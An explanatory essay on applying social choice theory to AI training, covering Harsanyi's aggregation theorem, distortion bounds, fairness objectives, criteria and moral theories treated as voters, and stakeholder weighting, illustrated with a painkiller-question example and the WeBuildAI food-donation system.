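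### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities. It applies when the options include lotteries and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group also ranks them by the expected value of some utility function, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. These assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

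By the third assumption, the group's value for a lottery depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two, and the group's value must also be halfway between its values for them. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant has this property, so the group's value must take that form.

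*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies a version of the theorem to an AI system that acts for several parties, which may be people, companies or states. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. If the parties share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are the parties' expected utilities. Because the system can randomize between policies, these points fill a shape with no dents. A straight line can therefore touch the shape at any Pareto-optimal point without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

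The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights and the first scale in the table above, R wins. If each of the 45 has a weight of 1.2 instead, D wins. Harsanyi's assumptions allow both sets of weights. As Blackorby and colleagues point out, the weights don't have to be positive unless a stronger condition is added. Requiring equal treatment makes the weights equal, but only after somebody has chosen a common scale.

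People's attitudes to risk may also distort the utilities. An annotator who dislikes risk will demand a high chance of the best reply before giving up a guaranteed middle one, so an answer of 90 percent may reflect caution more than a liking for the middle reply. Harsanyi's sum measures total well-being only if the utilities that explain people's choices among gambles also measure how well off they are.

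Peter Diamond and Sen objected to the assumption that the group follows expected utility. If two patients with equal weights both need a single dose of medicine, the sum is the same whether a coin toss decides who gets the dose or it goes straight to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also does not hold if people's beliefs differ. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 27. Splitting the cake gives each only 20.

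No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above that range Alice gets the whole cake, and below it Bob does. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot can mix splitting the cake with giving it all to the person with more weight, but the other person still expects at most 20. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the system then observes. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake shifts them to 9 to 1 in Alice's favor, so she gets the cake.

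This makes a shared system more attractive to people deciding whether to build one together, which is Critch and Russell's main concern. They hope it will help rival nations share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. But whatever the color turns out to be, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake would have produced 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each is confident that the other is wrong.

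Annotators can disagree about facts too. Some may want the AI to refuse to state a drug's dose because they think answering leads to more overdoses, while others want a direct answer because they think it prevents accidents. Giving more weight to the group that predicts better would also count its interests for more, which better forecasting doesn't justify. Blackorby and colleagues prefer a single set of probabilities based on the best available information. A developer following this approach would settle the factual question separately where possible and aggregate only what people want.

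### What a few more questions can buy

Collecting full utility scales is demanding, so several researchers have studied how much a little information beyond rankings helps. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the rule has every agent's complete ranking and can also query their utilities for particular alternatives. The simplest method collects each agent's utilities for their top λ alternatives, adds them up for each alternative and picks the one with the highest total. Its distortion is at most 1 + (m−1)/λ, where m is the number of alternatives. With 100 alternatives and ten queries per agent, this bound is 10.9, compared with 20 for the stable-lottery rule, which uses only rankings. The query method also returns a single winner and doesn't require utilities to sum to 1.

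With the utilities in the table above, asking each annotator one question shows only that everyone's favorite is worth 1, so the method picks D, the plurality winner. A second question shows that the 55 like their second choice almost as much as their first, while the 45 get nothing from their second choice. The method then picks R, which has the highest welfare on that scale.

A cleverer method uses binary search to find the lowest alternative in an agent's ranking that is still worth at least a given fraction of the favorite. It then assigns that alternative's utility to every alternative ranked above it. With several such cutoffs, the distortion stays below a constant however many alternatives there are, and each agent answers on the order of log² m questions, where m is the number of alternatives. The method saves questions only when the list is long. With ten alternatives, log² m in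 base 2 is already about 11, so it would be simpler to ask for all ten utilities.

The guarantees still hold when answers are wrong by a constant factor, though they are somewhat weaker. But the method adds up different people's answers without rescaling them, so it assumes that everyone uses the same scale. An annotator who uses larger numbers has more influence, which also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate.

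Other work uses only comparisons but asks each person for slightly more of them. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest welfare. If the developer chooses the directions of the comparisons at random and averages the differences between preferred and rejected responses, everything unrelated to a person's weights cancels out, and the result points in the direction of the average person's weights.

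This looks better than the lower bound for one comparison per user, but it depends on an additional assumption. Ge and colleagues scale every person's list of weights to the same length, which removes information about how much each person cares, just as making utilities sum to 1 does. Their method finds the best response for that scale but can't show whether the scale is right.

One comparison per person also can't show which features people disagree about. Suppose half of one population wants more caution and half wants less, while half of another wants more warmth and half wants less. Any single comparison splits both populations 50 to 50, but two comparisons per person can distinguish them. The first is between a cautious, warm reply and a bold, cold one, and the second is between a cautious, cold reply and a bold, warm one. People in the first population choose the cautious reply both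 times or never, while everyone in the second chooses it exactly once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. A developer could use this distribution to choose a small set of responses so that most people like at least one of them. One graded comparison per person, which records whether the person strongly prefers one response, is also enough if "strongly" means the same thing to every annotator. Developers who use Lambert's eight-point scale already collect such answers but discard the strength.

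Keertana Chidambaram and co-authors studied annotators whose noisy choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram's group also found that one comparison per person can be too little and that two are enough under mild conditions. An even split may also come from people who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how far binary data can separate these forced choices from lasting differences between people.

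Developers can also show people three responses and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal how people's utilities for different responses are correlated, and that best-of-three choices can, under certain structural conditions. The third option helps because two groups can produce identical pairwise comparisons and still have different favorites. This is also why a developer can't work out a plurality winner from pairwise comparisons.

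Halpern and colleagues note that the time a person takes to choose between responses can carry information about how strong their preference is. Measuring this time would require no extra questions. The idea is that people decide faster when they strongly prefer one response. The developer would have to separate this effect from those of reading speed, response length and distraction. Otherwise, a fast reader with weak preferences could appear to have strong ones.

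### Fairer objectives need more information

Welfare measured as average utility does not depend on how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 in both cases. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the equal response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

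A developer with one comparison per person can't apply this preference for equality. Half the people prefer the equal response and half prefer the unequal one, by the same amount. Swapping the two responses would reverse the right choice but leave the votes split 50 to 50.

With enough information, Nash welfare avoids part of the scaling problem because it needs no normalization. For the utilities in the table above, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare is the same on both scales. It picks D 45 percent of the time and R 55 percent of the time, in proportion to the sizes of the two camps.

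Nash welfare depends instead on where each person's zero point is set. Suppose the developer has to pick one reply and adds 1 to every utility so that no product is zero. R then has the highest Nash welfare. If the developer adds 1 for the 55 but only 0.01 for the 45, D wins, although each person's differences in utility between replies are unchanged. To use Nash welfare, the developer therefore has to judge what counts as getting nothing.

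MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors introduced in 2024, applies the maximin rule to groups. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and fits a separate reward model to each. It then trains one policy to maximize the lowest group's average reward, subject to the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. This protects a group regardless of its size. Without the penalty, if the 45 form one group and the other 55 another, the best policy on the first scale returns D 49 percent of the time and R 51 percent. These percentages would be the same if the 45 were only five people, whereas Nash welfare would reduce D's share to about 8 percent.

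Maximin also needs comparable levels, but a Bradley–Terry fit determines only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores can change which group appears worst off. If the developer adds 1 to the scores of the 55, the 45 look worse off under every policy that ever returns R, and the trained model always returns D. The developer therefore has to decide which scores count as equally bad for the two groups, because comparisons within each group can't determine this, however many are collected.

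## What changes when the voters are criteria instead of people?

Nobody can directly compare how strongly two people feel, but one evaluator who judges replies by several criteria can say how much each matters. Suppose a developer compares the three replies to the painkiller question on helpfulness, safety and honesty, with weights of 45, 35 and 20. Each criterion is then an agent, or factor, whose ranking orders the replies by how well they satisfy it. The direct answer comes last on honesty because it implies that one dose is dangerous for everybody.

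| Factor | Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 45 | D | H | R |
| Safety | 35 | R | H | D |
| Honesty | 20 | H | R | D |

These rankings are the same as those of the 100 annotators, so plurality still picks the direct answer D, instant runoff still picks the refusal R, and Borda still picks the hedged answer H. The difference is that the developer chose the weight of 45, but had to accept the opinions of the 45 annotators.

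With so few factors, a weight can be a poor guide to influence. Any two of these factors outweigh the third, so the head-to-head winners would be the same with weights of 49, 49 and 2. Honesty, with a weight of 2, would have as much influence on majority votes as either of the others. If helpfulness had a weight of 51, D would win every vote and the other two factors would have no influence. The Borda count has no such jumps, because each extra unit of weight adds the same number of points.

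### Which of Arrow's conditions still make sense?

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists choose between theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable algorithms for weighing these criteria but no neutral way to single out the right one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated the criteria as voters and asked whether Arrow's conditions apply to them. If the conditions are reasonable for criteria, no algorithm is acceptable, at least when scientists have three or more theories to choose from and only rankings to go on.

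Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in a textbook chapter on social choice theory, point out that anonymity, the requirement to treat all voters equally, is irrelevant once criteria differ in importance. A weaker version still applies, in which criteria can be swapped without changing the result only if their weights are swapped too.

It can also be unclear how many criteria there are, which is rarely a problem with people. Two criteria that always agree may be one concern with two names, whereas two annotators who always agree are still two people, each with a claim to be counted. Suppose the developer adds "harmlessness", which ranks the replies exactly as safety does, and gives it the same weight of 35. R now beats H by 70 to 65 and also has the highest Borda score, with 160 points against 155 for H and 90 for D. Users get a refusal because the developer has counted one concern twice.

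Splitting the original weight of 35 between safety and harmlessness would not change any result. Partial overlap is harder to correct. If two criteria produce similar rankings on thousands of prompts, that may mean that they overlap, but two separate concerns can also happen to favor the same replies. Okasha notes that a vague criterion may need dividing, as when "simplicity" covers both elegant mathematics and easy calculation, and each division raises a new question about weights.

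**Non-dictatorship.** Letting one criterion always decide may be acceptable, even though letting one person always decide is not. Okasha considers an empiricist who ranks theories by how well they fit the data and uses simplicity only to break ties. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. Okasha rejects it mainly because data contain noise, so a theory that fits them perfectly may be worse than one that fits slightly less well.

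Putting safety first in the same way has the same weakness. If a safety classifier scores the refusal at 0.991 and the hedged answer at 0.990, the difference may be noise, yet it would determine which one ranks higher. The other factors would matter only in exact ties, which strict rankings don't allow, so the developer would always return R.

A veto is a less extreme way to protect safety. Bouyssou and colleagues describe ELECTRE, a family of decision methods in which x cannot rank above y if x is worse than y on some criterion by more than a set threshold. Suppose D, H and R score 2, 8 and 9 out of 10 on safety, and the threshold is 5. D can't rank above H or R. H can still rank above R, and it wins because it beats R on both helpfulness and honesty. This veto needs scores, because a ranking doesn't show whether H is nearly as safe as R or nearly as dangerous as D.

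Michael Morreau objected to requiring an unrestricted domain when the voters are criteria. He argued that a rule need not handle every profile, because some profiles are impossible. If one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule need not cover the reverse order. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted this criticism but rejected Morreau's conclusion that it removed the threat from Arrow's theorem, because versions of the theorem also hold for many smaller sets of profiles.

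Fixing one factor's ranking can remove Arrow's impossibility. Suppose safety always ranks the replies R, H, D, while helpfulness can rank them in any order. A rule that always puts R first and orders D and H by helpfulness satisfies the Pareto principle and independence, and neither factor is a dictator. But this rule refuses every request. Okasha reports a more general result by the economist John Weymark for two criteria without ties, one of which has a fixed ranking. Some rule always satisfies Arrow's remaining conditions, but among any three alternatives, a single criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

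Morreau's objection is weaker for an AI developer, who needs one rule for millions of prompts, because safety can rank the same reply differently depending on the prompt. A refusal may be the safest reply to someone who is planning an overdose and the most dangerous one to a parent whose child has just swallowed the pills. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, defends unrestricted domain for a similar practical reason, arguing that the same rule should work whatever the theories, the criteria and the person applying them.

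**Independence.** When the voters are people, the best argument for relaxing independence was Maskin's, that the number of alternatives an agent ranks between x and y is evidence of how strongly the agent prefers x to y. This argument is weaker for criteria, because a developer can often measure how much safer R is than H. Violating independence is also more of a problem for criteria. Bouyssou and colleagues note that the options in a multi-criteria decision often change during the process, so it matters more how a method responds when someone adds or removes one.

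The theorems about misreporting lose most of their relevance, because a criterion has no interests that a false ranking could serve. The people who apply the criteria might still gain from misreporting, however. Boyer-Kassem mentions scientists who dislike a theory and exaggerate its faults on one criterion.

### Fewer voters, smaller losses

Most of the earlier guarantees for rules that see only rankings got worse as the number of alternatives grew. The lottery that picks one of the n agents at random, with equal probability, and returns its favorite has a distortion of at most n however many alternatives there are, which makes it much more useful for a few factors than for many annotators. The proof needs only that utilities are never negative:

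1. With probability 1/n, the lottery picks factor i and returns its favorite, which has at least as much utility for factor i as the best alternative, x, does.
2. The other draws can't reduce factor i's utility below zero, so its expected utility is at least 1/n of its utility for x.
3. Adding this up over all factors, the expected welfare is at least 1/n of the welfare of x.

With three factors and 100 candidate responses, the bound is 3, compared with 20 for the stable-lottery rule. A bound of 3 is also the best possible for the table above, for the same reason as with the 100 annotators when their utilities were unrestricted.

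The developer should draw each factor with equal probability even if the factors have different weights, because a weight only multiplies a factor's utilities and the proof holds for utilities of any size. If the developer drew factors in proportion to their weights, honesty would come up only one time in five. If honesty were the only factor on which the replies differed much, the loss could then be a factor of 5.

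The lottery is unnecessary if every factor's best reply scores 1 and its worst scores 0. D then scores 1 on helpfulness, which contributes 0.45 to its weighted total. No reply can total more than 1, so always returning D guarantees at least 45 percent of the best possible total. But D scores 0 on safety and honesty, so low distortion doesn't show that a reply is acceptable.

### When one evaluator can skip the vote

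All of this depends on what "utility" means for a factor. A factor's utility measures only how well an alternative satisfies the criterion. Nobody benefits from a reply's high honesty score in the way an annotator benefits from a reply they like.

Software can often put numbers on alternatives where people may find it hard. Boutilier and colleagues contrast their work with a model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia, in which the agents are programs that can compute exact utilities and vote only because they can't send each other much data. In that model, a program can vote for each alternative with a probability proportional to its utility, so that strong preferences show up in the totals. A developer whose scoring models all run in the same data center can skip the voting and add up the scores directly.

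To add scores on different criteria, the developer needs an exchange rate between the criteria. In an election, no voter can supply such a rate between voters, but Bouyssou and colleagues point out that a person who decides by several criteria usually has some overall preferences already, and can use the easy comparisons to settle the hard ones. Suppose the developer finds a reply that scores 8 on helpfulness and 4 on safety exactly as good as one that scores 5 on helpfulness and 6 on safety. Three points of helpfulness are then worth two points of safety, so each point of safety counts 1.5 times as much as a point of helpfulness.

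| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Helpfulness + 1.5 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| H | 6 | 8 | **18** |
| R | 0 | 9 | 13.5 |

These totals involve no vote, and adding a fourth reply would not change them. The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. Going from 2 to 4 on safety may matter far more than going from 8 to 10. If so, the developer has to use more comparisons of the same kind to convert the scores into values before adding them. If the answers contradict each other, the developer may not have stable overall preferences.

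Writers on engineering design have argued since the 1990s about whether Arrow's theorem applies when the voters are criteria. *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) concludes that it applies only indirectly to the field. Others hold that it applies in full, and that methods which start from the designer's overall preferences solve a different and easier problem. I think each side is right about different cases. An engineer who can say how much extra weight a stronger bracket is worth doesn't need a voting rule, but a committee with a list of criteria and no agreed trade-offs does. Arrow and Raynaud addressed the second kind of problem in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986). They studied industrial decisions with many criteria that may conflict or have no common measure, and proposed deriving a ranking method from axioms to minimize distortion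 from personal biases, though they conceded that some subjective choices would remain.

Some criteria can be combined without a common unit by multiplying them. In Okasha's main example, a Bayesian scores a theory by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives the evidence. A theory with a prior of 0.3 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.4 scores 0.12, so it ranks above a theory with a prior of 0.6 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, which scores 0.06. Doubling every prior would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged. Multiplication works here because both scales have a true zero, which makes a percentage gain on one comparable with a percentage loss on the other.

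Jacob Stegenga objected that few scientific criteria can be measured this well, and Okasha largely agreed. The same doubt applies to the criteria for judging replies. In the table, R has a product of zero because its helpfulness score is zero. If the developer had scored helpfulness from 5 to 15 instead of 0 to 10, R's product would have been 45 and D's would have been 30.

Boyer-Kassem proposes a middle option between rankings and numbers, in which the evaluator grades each theory on each criterion, for example as Excellent, Good, Fair or Poor. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also uses grades to avoid Okasha's impossibility result. Infinitely many rules that use grades satisfy counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Boyer-Kassem prefers Majority Judgment, which gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties using the grades nearest the median.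 It is the only one of these rules that limits the effect of exaggerated or mistaken grades when the criteria pull in opposite directions.

Suppose H gets Good on helpfulness and safety and Excellent on honesty. With the weights above, its median grade is Good. If R gets Poor on helpfulness, Excellent on safety and Good on honesty, its median is also Good, but H wins the tie because none of its grades is below the median.

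Majority Judgment has a serious flaw for this purpose. A reply that is Excellent on helpfulness and honesty but Poor on safety gets an overall grade of Excellent, because helpfulness and honesty together carry 65 percent of the weight. The overall grade depends only on the total weight behind each grade, not on which criteria received it. Boyer-Kassem suggests that a veto could override the ranking for certain combinations of grades, and a developer would need one here.

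The rule also creates a new problem when several people apply several criteria. Here is one reply, with equal weights, adapted from Boyer-Kassem's example:

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Good | Good | Fair | **Good** |
| Safety | Good | Fair | Fair | **Fair** |
| Honesty | Fair | Good | Fair | **Fair** |
| Median | **Good** | **Good** | **Fair** | |

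The reply gets Good if each evaluator first reaches an overall grade, but Fair if the developer first finds the median on each criterion. Swapping the rows and columns produces a second reply with the opposite results, so the order of the two steps determines which reply wins. Averaging numerical scores gives the same result in either order.

### Moral theories as voters

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar choice. The theories rank the options differently, and it may be impossible to compare how much is at stake under each. For example, a theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but there is no obvious way to tell whether the choice matters more under one theory or the other. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that one should maximize expected value across theories when such comparisons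 are possible. They recommend a Borda count when the theories provide only rankings, with each theory weighted by how probable the person thinks it is.

In one example, a judge is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but knows that a crowd will riot and kill several people if the court acquits him. She can convict (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks these A, B, C, 34 percent in common-sense morality, which ranks them B, C, A, and 31 percent in a theory of duty, which ranks them C, B, A. If she follows the theory she finds most probable, she convicts a man she believes is innocent. The Borda count favors a retrial, which no theory ranks last and which gets 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

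Condorcet methods also pick B. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer Borda because it satisfies what they call Updating Consistency, the condition that becoming more confident in a theory should not make the result worse according to that theory. Borda satisfies it because extra weight on a theory always gives more points to the options that theory ranks higher. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this condition the key reason for choosing Borda and says that very few voting systems satisfy it.

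Instant runoff can fail Updating Consistency badly. With the same three rankings of the painkiller replies, and weights of 25 for helpfulness, 40 for safety and 35 for honesty, it eliminates D first, D's weight moves to H, and H wins. If the developer raises helpfulness to 34 and shrinks the other two in proportion, to 35.2 for safety and 30.8 for honesty, it eliminates H first, H's weight moves to R, and R wins. Putting more weight on helpfulness has produced the least helpful reply. Developers adjust weights often, so Updating Consistency matters at least as much to them as it does to philosophers.

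Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that Borda and other methods that avoid comparisons between theories can prescribe a series of choices that every theory ranks below the opposite choices. Suppose there are three theories with equal weights and three yes-or-no decisions. Each "yes" is a gain of 1 according to two of the theories and a loss of 5 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. "Yes" wins every vote by two to one, but the three decisions together are a net loss of 3 according to each theory, so "no" throughout would have been better according to all three.

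An AI system that takes a separate vote among its criteria for every prompt could make this mistake. Adding up the gains and losses would avoid it, but only if they are on a common scale. Voting on the three decisions together would also avoid it, since all three theories rank three refusals above three approvals. But a model's decisions can't all be grouped this way, because nobody can list every prompt it will receive.

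Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose bargaining instead. Delegates in an imaginary parliament represent each moral theory in proportion to the person's credence in it. They negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a small minority has something to offer. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an option with hardly any support from being chosen by chance.

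Newberry and Ord's main argument against weighted sums is that they tend to favor extreme options. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 6 on both. With credences of 70 and 30 percent in the two theories, A has the highest weighted sum, at 7.3 against 6 for C. In a parliament with 70 and 30 delegates, if all delegates vote for their favorites, the theories' expected scores are 7.3 and 3.7. But if all 30 minority delegates and 30 majority delegates agree to vote for C, the expected scores rise to 7.6 and 4, and C wins by 60 votes to 40.

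Newberry and Ord also suggest that a parliament could choose compromises that no weighted sum would pick, such as one that scores 5 according to both theories. That seems doubtful if the delegates care about expected scores. With equal numbers of delegates, the lottery between A and B gives each side 5.5, and with unequal numbers, at least one side would do better with the lottery than with the compromise.

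The larger difficulty is that the parliament is not yet a complete method. In their example, a diner who gives some credence to each of four views about animals chooses between pork, clams and lentils. They conclude that the parliament would probably choose lentils, but they base this on their judgment of how strongly each group of delegates would object. They admit that specifying the rules fully may be as hard as designing an ideal government. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the idea using the mathematical theory of bargaining, which replaces the imagined negotiations with a formula.

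### Tests, fairness goals and written principles

AI researchers also treat criteria as voters, often to compare models. Marc Lanctot and co-authors proposed in 2023 treating each task in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the models. This avoids averaging scores that have different units, such as points in a game and percentages of correct answers. But it brings back the problem of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five. Then model C is added, which does worse than B on all five tasks but better than A on the two that A lost. The Borda scores are now 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C, so adding a model that nobody would choose has moved the lead from A to B.

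Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found in 2024 that the more a benchmark's tasks disagree about the models, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to irrelevant changes. Benchmark designers therefore face a trade-off, because if the tasks all agree, one task would be enough.

Recommender systems can also treat criteria as voters. In SCRUF-D, a system developed by Robin Burke, Amanda Aird and co-authors, each fairness goal, such as giving enough exposure to loans in poor regions or to songs by little-known artists, is an agent. The system chooses which agents take part in each recommendation, partly based on which goals it has recently neglected. A voting rule then combines those agents' preferences with the user's predicted tastes. A goal's influence can therefore vary over time, which would be hard to justify for a human voter but makes sense for a goal that the system has already met.

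The closest parallel in language model training is constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by a list of written principles and the developer trains on those judgments instead of human ones. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the developer repeatedly draws a principle from the list and has the model revise its answer to follow it. The developer then shows a model some of the principles and two responses, and records which response the model prefers.

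If each comparison uses a single principle drawn at random, the principles are the voters. The reward model isn't given the principle behind each judgment, so the principle is hidden context, and the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda scores across the principles. If the developer drew the three factors above in proportion to their weights, the reward model would be exactly the same as the one from the 100 annotators. If each comparison uses several principles at once, the judging model weighs them itself, and nobody has specified how.

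Drawing principles at random also makes double counting easy to overlook. If a list has ten principles about avoiding harm and two about being useful, and each is equally likely to be drawn, avoiding harm gets five times the weight of being useful. Whoever wrote the list may not have intended that ratio. Conitzer and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI described choosing their principles in "a fairly ad-hoc way". A developer can correct the ratio by grouping principles that express the same concern and giving each group a weight, but must first decide which principles belong together.

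## What happens when stakeholder groups vote, and what have built systems shown?

A developer who groups principles that express the same concern is deciding how many voters there are. Giving votes to stakeholder groups requires the same decision about people. Suppose doctors, patients and parents will vote on how a chatbot answers the painkiller question. The developer first has to decide whether nurses belong with the doctors, how to count a parent who is also a patient, and whether people who have lost someone to an overdose should be a fourth group.

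Conitzer and colleagues distinguish groups that exist in advance, such as countries, from groups that a developer forms from the feedback. Groups that exist in advance are easy to explain, but their members may disagree with each other more than with outsiders. Members of groups formed from feedback have similar opinions because the developer sorts people by opinion, but a different sorting method could produce different groups.

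Each group also needs representatives. The developer can draw a random sample of its members, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the members hold an election or delegate their votes to people they trust. Small children and animals can't do any of this, so the developer has to appoint someone to represent them.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) analyzes how large a random sample of opinions has to be. In the simplest version, there are many yes-or-no issues, and each opinion comes from a random person on a random issue. The number of opinions needed grows with the complexity of the set of policies the developer is choosing from, and roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable gap between how well a policy matches the sample and how well it matches the population. It doesn't depend on the size of the population. The guarantee requires random sampling, but the systems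 below relied on volunteers or paid participants.

A group's votes can be weighted by its size, which would favor patients on the painkiller question, by its stake in the outcome, which would favor people at risk of an overdose, or by its expertise, which would favor doctors. Voting theory normally requires treating voters equally, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers may have reasons not to, for instance because some evaluators are more experienced. I find this convincing when groups disagree about which dose is dangerous, but much less so when they disagree about whether adults should be told.

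### Winning by groups and losing by people

Suppose three groups of three people choose between A and B, and each group then casts one vote for its majority's choice.

| | For A | For B | Group's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Group 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Group 3 | 0 | 3 | B |
| All nine people | 4 | **5** | **A**, by two groups to one |

A wins more groups, even though more people prefer B. Weighting the groups by size would not change the result, because they are all the same size. The mismatch arises because a group's vote doesn't show whether its members were split or unanimous. With 101 groups of 101 people, A could win with the support of only 51 people in each of 51 groups, or about 25 percent of the population.

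The result also depends on who is in which group. If two groups each have two B supporters and one A supporter, and the remaining three people form the third group, B wins by two groups to one. Counting by groups is defensible when each group has a claim of its own, as states do in a federation, but less so when a developer drew the groups for convenience.

A group may not have a ranking to report. If its three members rank the options like the three annotators in the earlier majority cycle, the group can't be treated as an agent with a linear order unless somebody chooses a rule for its internal vote. That choice can decide the election. In Conitzer and colleagues' profile of 23 voters, the Borda count puts C above A, while instant runoff puts A above C. If these voters are one of three equally weighted groups, and the other two disagree about A and C, the first group's rule determines which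 of the two wins.

A developer can avoid both problems by adding up individuals' Borda points instead of asking each group for a winner or a ranking. If each group's weight is proportional to its size, the result is the same as in one large election. With other weights, some people's points count for more than others', but the margins within each group still affect the result.

### Food donations

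412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organizations such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers deliver it. Dispatchers used to choose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building an algorithm to recommend recipients, with donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and staff as the voters. It works in four steps:

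1. **Model each participant.** Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation, given eight factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these factors to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and choose between the two models.
2. **Rank.** For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organizations.
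3. **Combine.** A weighted Borda count turns these rankings into one.
4. **Decide.** A dispatcher sees the top twelve organizations, with an explanation of each recommendation, and picks one.

All but one participant thought that a group's weight should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights that participants proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its members. The table shows how this affected each of the 23 models.

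| Group | Models | Share of votes | Share per model | Group's share if all models counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% | 13% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% | 26% |

One staff member counted for about as much as five recipient organizations or eight donors. Participants justified the greater weight for staff by saying that staff know the whole operation. Nearly all participants, including donors, gave donors the lowest weight or tied them for lowest. But the weights also came from a vote, in which fifteen people who had volunteered for the study proposed weights and the researchers counted each proposal equally.

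The people who eat the food perhaps had the largest stake, but they had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. The group with the most expertise had nearly half of the voting weight. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version.

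They tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table runs from 0, if every organization gets the same number of donations, to 100, if one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | **42** |
| Median poverty rate in recipient's area | 18.3% | **21.6%** |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | **5.5 miles** |

Choosing recipients at random produced an even distribution, with a Gini index of 32, so evenness alone is not a sign of good aggregation. The algorithm's more impressive result was sending food to poorer areas without longer drives.

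It is unclear how much of this improvement came from voting. Many other ways of combining the models might have done as well, because all four groups put distance among their top three factors and favored organizations in greater need. Lee and colleagues did not compare Borda with another rule, or with a single participant's model. The test was also a simulation, so it could not show whether dispatchers would follow the recommendations or organizations would accept the food.

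The researchers chose Borda on social choice grounds, citing its simplicity, its tolerance of errors in the models, its consistency when two electorates merge, and the guarantee that raising an option in someone's ranking never hurts that option. Participants liked the rule, and some called it democratic. But the researchers explained only Borda to them, and three said they had trouble thinking of an alternative to it, so their approval is weak evidence that they would prefer it to other rules.

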